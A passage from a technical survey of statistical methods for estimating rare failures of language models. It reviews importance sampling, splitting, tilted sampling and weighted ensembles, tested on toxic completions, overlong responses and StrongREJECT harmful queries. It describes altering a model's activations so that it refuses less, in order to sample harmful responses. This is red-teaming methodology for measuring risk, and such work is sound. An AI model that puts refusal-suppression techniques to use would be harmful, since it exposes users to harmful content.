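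| MNIST, dominating points (*Over-Conservativeness*) | 784 | too rare for ten million plain draws | None; plain Monte Carlo at higher noise | 100 dominating points, regions unknown | Confidence intervals, effect of adding points |
| Runway detector (Moss and colleagues) | 2 | 0.0058 | None | No | Convergence of the estimate, coverage of the inputs |
| F-16 (Kruse and colleagues) | 202 | 0.00061 | Plain Monte Carlo | Yes, two | Error against the reference, coverage of known failures |

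## Tests on language models

Tests on language models estimate either the share of random prompts that make the model fail or the share of random responses to a fixed prompt that count as failures. In both cases x is a sequence of tokens, so a proposal can be slightly wrong in many coordinates when the sequence is long.

### Weights of token sequences

The importance weight of a sequence of T tokens is a product with one ratio per token:

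w(x) = ∏ p(xₜ | earlier tokens) / q(xₜ | earlier tokens), with t running from 1 to T.

The KL divergence of the failure distribution from the proposal is the sum, over tokens, of the average divergence between their next-token distributions. Suppose each term is 0.05 nats, about the divergence of a fair coin from one that lands heads 65% of the time. Over 200 tokens the total is 10 nats, so by the exp(KL) rule an estimate needs about 22,000 draws before it starts to be accurate. If the two distributions differ only in the first 20 tokens, the total is 1 nat and the rule gives about 3 draws.

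A tester can aim for this by letting an altered model write the first 20 tokens and the original model write the rest, which makes every later ratio 1. This works only if the opening largely determines whether the response fails. Let ψ be the probability that the original model produces a failure from a given opening. Handing over to the original model increases the divergence by the average of ln(1/ψ) over the openings of failing responses. If ψ is ½, the increase is 0.7 nats and the number of draws required rises from 3 to 5. If ψ is 1/1,000, the increase is 6.9 nats and about 2,700 draws are required.

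The weights must use the probabilities with which the deployed model samples its tokens. Lowering the temperature makes probable tokens more probable, which changes p and therefore the failure probability.

### Random prompts

Wu and Hilton tested small transformers with one, two and four layers on eight distributions of prompts. They counted a prompt as a failure if one chosen token was the model's most probable next token. Each method could run the model 65,536 times per estimate. The failure probabilities ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. With that many runs, plain Monte Carlo would find 0.7 failures on average at 10⁻⁵ and almost never any at 10⁻⁹.

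They built two importance samplers. The first draws each prompt token independently, favouring tokens that raise the score of the chosen output. It identifies these tokens from the model's gradients, averaged over many prompts. The weight is a simple product, but the proposal cannot represent a failure that depends on two tokens occurring together.

The second sampler targets a distribution proportional to p(x)·e^(s(x)/τ), where s(x) is the score of the chosen output and τ controls how strongly the sampler favours high scores. A Markov chain explores this distribution by changing one token at a time. The target probabilities are known only up to a constant, which the tester must also estimate.

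Wu and Hilton compared both samplers with extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts and estimates the rare probability from the tail of that distribution. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both were better than plain Monte Carlo. The first sampler did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this difference to interactions between tokens.

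The reference estimates came from about 4.3 billion plain draws for each distribution. At a probability of 10⁻⁵, that gives about 43,000 failures, enough to reveal any failure region with an appreciable share of the total. At 10⁻⁹, it gives about four, so the reference estimate has a relative standard error of nearly 50%. This is still one of the best-checked tests of importance sampling on neural networks, though it covers single tokens and very small models. Extrapolation is less accurate but has the advantage of not needing to find a prompt that triggers the failure.

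### A Gaussian in place of the prompt distribution

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) define a new nominal distribution to avoid working directly in the space of prompts. Their method, RareTrap, draws a vector of 200 standard normal values. A fixed random map turns this vector into 40 points in the embedding space of a second language model, the *surrogate*, where every token has a position. The tokens nearest to those points form the prompt.

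The failures are responses that have at least 20,000 tokens or consist almost entirely of repetition. RareTrap moves the Gaussian vectors towards these failures by splitting, with 1,000 samples at each level, so it has no importance weights that could degenerate. It also needs only the target model's responses, so testers can apply it to commercial models.

The result is a probability over the prompts that the map produces, which exclude most sentences a user might type. For NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated probability of an overlong response is 0.545 when the model serves as its own surrogate and 0.0093 when a small Qwen model does. These figures don't conflict, because each surrogate defines a different nominal distribution. Eshra and colleagues describe the results as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often failures occur in deployment. When they tested Claude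 Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts. The two commercial models also answered with random sampling, so their estimates reflect randomness in both the prompt and the response.

In four settings, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from plain Monte Carlo. Many of the failures were common. In 16 of 40 settings on open models, 200 plain draws were enough, so splitting never began.

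In the Nemotron test with the Qwen surrogate, the severity thresholds went from 637 tokens to 1,267 and then straight to 20,000. The method therefore depends on whether prompts that cause moderately long answers are close to prompts that cause endless ones. If some endless answers come from prompts whose neighbours all give short answers, splitting would tend to miss those failure regions.

### Random responses from a harm-prone model

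Angell and colleagues used 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, to estimate how often five models trained to refuse such requests give harmful responses.

The proposal is a copy of the target model whose internal activations are altered, with adjustable strength, so that it refuses less often. The tester can also switch back to the original model after a chosen number of tokens, or mix the two models' next-token probabilities. For each target model, Angell and colleagues chose these settings with a form of the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the queries, then used them for every query. In a test with 500 draws per estimate, the chosen proposal had a lower mean squared error than proposals with other strengths on all five models.

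The mixing gives less protection than an ordinary defensive mixture because it happens at every token. If the original model has a 10% share at each step, each token's ratio is at most 10, but the weight of a 200-token response can be as large as 10²⁰⁰. Drawing one whole response in ten from the original model would cap every weight at 10.

They compared importance sampling estimates from 1,000 draws per query with reference estimates from 10,000 plain Monte Carlo draws. Most estimates agreed well, but the comparison excluded every query whose reference estimate was zero. The table gives an estimate of how many queries this removed, based on their separate count of queries that produced at least one harmful response in 10,000 draws.

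| Model | Queries with a harmful response in 10,000 draws | Queries without one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.9% | 36.1% |
| Phi-4 | 27.1% | 72.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 17.9% | 82.1% |

The comparison is therefore thorough for the least safe model but covers under a third of the queries for the two safest. It also becomes unreliable near its lower limit. A query with a true probability of 0.00001 has about a 10% chance of producing at least one harmful response in 10,000 draws. If it does, its reference estimate is at least 0.0001, which is at least ten times too high, and a correct importance sampling estimate would look too low by the same factor.

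Estimates below that limit are unchecked. For one query, the estimate for Phi-4 is 5 × 10⁻¹², and a reference with a 10% standard error would take 2 × 10¹³ draws. Ten thousand plain draws with no harmful response would only show that the probability is below 0.0003, which is 60 million times the estimate. A reworded version of the same query has an estimated probability of 0.0015. Phi-4 may be 300 million times more likely to answer the second version harmfully, or the first estimate may be far too low because the altered model wrote harmful responses in a style that Phi-4 almost never uses and missed the ones Phi-4 is more likely to give. In the one-dimensional example where the proposal overshot the failure boundary, the estimate was 30,000 times too low for a similar reason.

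For the same original query, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B is zero, but the estimate for one of the rewordings is 0.14. A zero from importance sampling is weaker evidence than a zero from plain Monte Carlo. If 1,000 plain Monte Carlo draws contain no failures, the 3/n rule bounds the failure probability at 0.003, but no bound follows if the draws come from an altered model.

Angell and colleagues also checked rewordings. For each query, they took the version with the highest estimate out of 25, drew 200 plain responses to it, and found that the harmful share matched the estimate, again leaving out zeros. This is good evidence that the high estimates are real. The check could not reveal a rewording whose harmful responses the proposal had missed, because such a rewording would have a low estimate and would seldom be selected.

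The judge's errors can also create failure regions, because the method estimates how often the judge flags a response. A judge that wrongly flagged one ordinary response in 10,000 would create a failure region with a probability of 0.0001. An altered model that writes mostly harmful responses might never sample from that region.

All these tests use single questions and models that answer without a long chain of reasoning. Angell and colleagues show how the formula extends to reasoning models and conversations, but do not test it on either. At a divergence of 0.05 nats per token, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would give a total of 500 nats, so a usable proposal would have to match the failure distribution almost perfectly at nearly every token.

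### Tilted sampling

With a different proposal, the weight can depend on one number instead of every token. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, choose a measurable property of the response, φ(x), and define the *tilted distribution*

p_λ(x) = p(x)·e^(−λφ(x)) / Z(λ),

where λ sets the strength of the tilt and Z(λ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The importance weight is p(x)/p_λ(x) = Z(λ)·e^(λφ(x)). All the token probabilities cancel, so small mismatches cannot build up along the sequence.

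The difficulty is that nobody can sample from p_λ one token at a time. Dorman and colleagues use a Markov chain that cuts the current response at a random point, generates a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. They run chains at several values of λ and treat all the samples as draws from one mixture with components p_λⱼ and shares αⱼ. The weight is then

w(x) = 1 / Σ αⱼ·e^(−λⱼφ(x))/Z(λⱼ).

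The constants Z(λⱼ) are unknown, but each is an average that the tester can estimate from the same samples. This gives one equation for each constant, and the tester solves the equations together.

Dorman and colleagues demonstrate the method on a model with eight million parameters trained on simple children's stories. They estimate how often the model writes text that is very hard to read and how often it writes a completion with an unusually high or low probability. They chose this model so that they could generate millions of samples, and they leave safety failures to later work.

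Tilting removes one cause of uneven weights, but a chain can still miss failure regions. To reach a failure with a different opening, the chain has to cut the response near the start and have the model write the rest again. The model will usually write an ordinary response, which a strong tilt rejects, so the chain may keep the same opening for a very long time. Starting chains from several different failures would help, if the tester has found them.

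### Weighted ensemble sampling

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do without a proposal and let the original model write every token. Their method comes from molecular simulation and is closely related to splitting. It works on many partial responses at once:

1. Start N empty responses, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the model extend every response by a few tokens.
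3. Sort the partial responses into bins according to how likely they seem to end in failure.
4. Give each occupied bin about the same number of places. Fill the places by drawing from the bin's responses in proportion to their weights, and divide the bin's total weight equally among the copies.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the responses are complete, then add up the weights of the failures.

Suppose eight partial responses each have a weight of 0.125, and six look harmless and two look risky. The harmless bin has a total weight of 0.75 and the risky bin 0.25. After step 4, each bin has four responses, with a weight of 0.1875 each in the harmless bin and 0.0625 each in the risky bin. If two of the risky four become failures and no other response does, the estimate is 0.125.

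The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins. If a response has weight w in a bin with total weight W and m places, the expected number of copies is m·w/W, and each copy has weight W/m. The expected total weight of the copies is therefore w, the response's original weight.

The bins do affect the variance. Liu and colleagues prove that, for large N, each sorting step contributes

Σ (π²/α)·(U + V)

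to N times the variance, summed over the bins. Here π is the bin's nominal probability and α is its share of the N places. U is the uncertainty that the next few tokens add, and V measures how much the chance of eventual failure varies among responses in the bin. A bin that mixes doomed responses with harmless ones has a large V.

The method can also miss a failure region this way. If the early tokens of a type of failure look harmless, they fall into a crowded bin that loses most of its members at step 4. The few that survive have large weights, so the estimate stays unbiased even though most runs contain no failures of that type.

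### An ESS of 4,085 and an estimate of zero

The first experiment measures how often a small story-writing model produces a toxic 20-token continuation. The comparison includes the method of Angell and colleagues and *twisted* sampling, an earlier method that learns from partial responses which tokens lead to failure. Every method had 14,336 draws, of which the two proposal-based methods used 10,240 for training. The reference probability for one of the four prompts was 0.0000124.

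The table gives results over repeated runs, except in the first row, which is calculated. The last column is the variance of plain Monte Carlo divided by that of the method, so a value above 1 means an improvement.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that gave zero | Reported ESS | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 0.0000124 | 0.0000294 | 84% | – | 1 |
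| Twisted sampling | 0.0000137 | 0.0000431 | 12.5% | 732 | 0.47 |
| Harm-prone model | 0.0000167 | 0.0000372 | 10.9% | 747 | 0.63 |
| Weighted ensemble, bins by severity score | 0.0000186 | 0.0000479 | 5.9% | 751 | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, random bins | 0.0000214 | 0.0000700 | 91.2% | 4,085 | 0.18 |
| Weighted ensemble, hybrid bins | 0.0000129 | 0.0000200 | 2.9% | 752 | 2.2 |

The random bins are a control unrelated to toxicity. With them, 91% of the runs returned zero, slightly more than plain Monte Carlo would, yet this version has by far the highest ESS, at 4,085. Liu and colleagues define the ESS over failing samples only, so it cannot exceed the number of failures, about 14 per run. The reported value must therefore come from the weights of all the samples. It is also the same for all four prompts, although the number of failures differs. Read this way, it is another example of a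 high ESS over all the weights with almost no information about failures.

The hybrid version sorts early partial responses by the model's internal activations and switches to the severity score once there is enough text to judge. It is the only version in the table that beats plain Monte Carlo, by a factor of about two. Its average estimate differs from the reference by only 4%, but this is partly luck. The relative standard error is 28% for the reference, which rests on 13 failures, and about 25% for the average over 40 runs. Liu and colleagues tried 32 such settings on this prompt, with errors from 1% to 467%. On another prompt, using 16 bins instead of 12 raised the error from 10% to 91%.

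That other prompt also gives the clearest case of a weighted ensemble missing failures. With bins based on the severity score alone, 46% of the final responses were toxic, the reported ESS was 643, and the calculated efficiency was 24 times that of plain Monte Carlo. But the average estimate was 0.0000027, about one eighth of the reference value of 0.0000219. The runs agreed well with each other because most of them missed the same large part of the failure probability, as in the cross-entropy tests, where nearly every run lost one region.

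### Jailbreak queries

The second experiment uses StrongREJECT queries on two models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each method had 1,024 draws. The proposal-based methods used 768 of these for training and 256 for the estimate. The reference probabilities come from 10,000 plain draws and range from 0.17% to 3.8%, so these failures are not very rare.

The table gives the error of the average over five runs. The last column is the relative standard error that plain Monte Carlo would have with the same five runs of 1,024 draws.

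| Model and type of query | Reference | Harm-prone model: ESS | Error | Weighted ensemble (hybrid): ESS | Error | Plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, disinformation | 2.59% | 5.9 | 31% | 5.9 | 14% | 9% |
| Llama, hate | 3.79% | 4.7 | 44% | 6.0 | 16% | 7% |
| Llama, illegal goods | 0.25% | 1.0 | 129% | 1.6 | 26% | 28% |
| Llama, non-violent crime | 0.83% | 2.2 | 47% | 1.4 | 17% | 15% |
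| Llama, sexual content | 1.24% | 3.9 | 33% | 4.0 | 7% | 12% |
| Llama, violence | 0.43% | 1.0 | 130% | 1.6 | 22% | 21% |
| Qwen, disinformation | 3.61% | 11.3 | 64% | 12.9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen, hate | 0.38% | 1.0 | 73% | 0.4 | 27% | 23% |
| Qwen, illegal goods | 2.58% | 2.0 | 92% | 13.3 | 35% | 9% |
| Qwen, non-violent crime | 0.71% | 1.0 | 86% | 1.6 | 9% | 17% |
| Qwen, sexual content | 2.17% | 1.0 | 95% | 11.2 | 12% | 9% |
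| Qwen, violence | 0.17% | 0.0 | 100% | 0.4 | 13% | 34% |

In these tests, an ESS near 1 correctly warned of a poor estimate. With the harm-prone model, every setting with an ESS of 1 had an error of at least 73%. Twisted sampling did even worse in most settings, with errors between 45% and 100%. The weighted ensemble had the lowest error in every row, but plain Monte Carlo would have done about as well at these probabilities. The standard error of plain Monte Carlo was larger than the weighted ensemble's error in only four of the twelve settings.

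The ESS column does not always follow the stated formula. For twisted sampling on one Qwen query, the reported average over five runs is 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰. Under the formula, a run's ESS is zero if it contains no failures and at least 1 otherwise, so the average must be either zero or at least 0.2.

Liu and colleagues developed the weighted ensemble themselves, while the harm-prone model is a competing method that they ran with its published code and default settings. Their figures suggest that the competing method was not working properly on these queries. A good proposal produces failures far more often than the original model and gives them weights well below 1. In ten of the twelve settings, the harm-prone model gave harmful responses less often than the original. On the Qwen query about sexual content, it gave them in 0.1% of draws, compared with 2.17% for the original model. The estimates on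 Qwen also nearly equal the share of harmful draws, so the few harmful responses had an average weight of about 1. The table is therefore evidence about one unsuccessful use of the method, with a quarter of the draws that Angell and colleagues used for each estimate.

### Widening the definition of failure

The most informative test for missed regions again used the toxic stories, where the harm-prone model had worked, producing failures in about 40% of draws or more. Liu and colleagues first ran every method on one of the prompts with a toxicity threshold of 5. They then lowered the threshold and recomputed the estimates from the same samples and weights, so that some continuations that had counted as harmless now counted as failures.

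| Toxicity threshold | Reference probability | Twisted sampling | Harm-prone model | Weighted ensemble (hybrid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (original) | 0.000044 | +8% | +3% | −4% |
| 4.5 | 0.000066 | −16% | −20% | +3% |
| 4 | 0.000122 | −37% | −36% | −1% |
| 3 | 0.000289 | −61% | −58% | −1% |

At the original threshold, all three methods match the reference to within its error. At the lowest threshold, the two proposal-based estimates are about 60% too low and capture only 27% and 31% of the probability that the wider definition adds. On the prompt in the earlier table, they are 84% and 88% too low.

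This is direct evidence about missed regions because the testers know which failures they added and have a separate estimate of their probability. That estimate has a relative standard error of 6%, since about 257 of the million plain draws behind the reference fall among the added failures. The samples gave the right answer for one failure set and a wrong answer for a larger one when only the labels changed, whereas in most tests a missed region is only one possible explanation of a low estimate.

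Liu and colleagues also prove how large the error must be. Let ρ be the added failures' share of the new failure probability, and η the share of proposal draws that land among them. The relative variance of an estimate from n draws is then at least

(ρ²/η − 1)/n.

In the last row of the table, ρ is 0.85. If η were 0.0001, an estimate from 4,096 draws would have a relative standard deviation of at least 132%, and about two runs in three would contain none of the added failures. The ideal proposal has an η of zero because it never produces anything outside the original failure set. But a real language model gives every token some probability, so the support condition still holds and the added failures are only undersampled.

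The test measures what happens to failures the tester did not know to look for, as is usually the case when testing a neural network. It does not show that the proposals missed part of their original target. The added failures are milder versions of the original ones, and a completely different kind of harmful response could be even less likely to appear in the samples.

The test also favours the weighted ensemble because lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 makes failures 6.6 times as common, which automatically helps any method that takes all its text from the original model. Plain Monte Carlo with the same 40 runs would have a relative standard error of about 8% at the lowest threshold. In the case where sorting by severity score missed most failures above a threshold of 7, the same samples gave an estimate within 1% of the reference at a threshold of 3. Those samples covered the common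 failures well and the rarest ones badly, while the proposal-based samples did the opposite.
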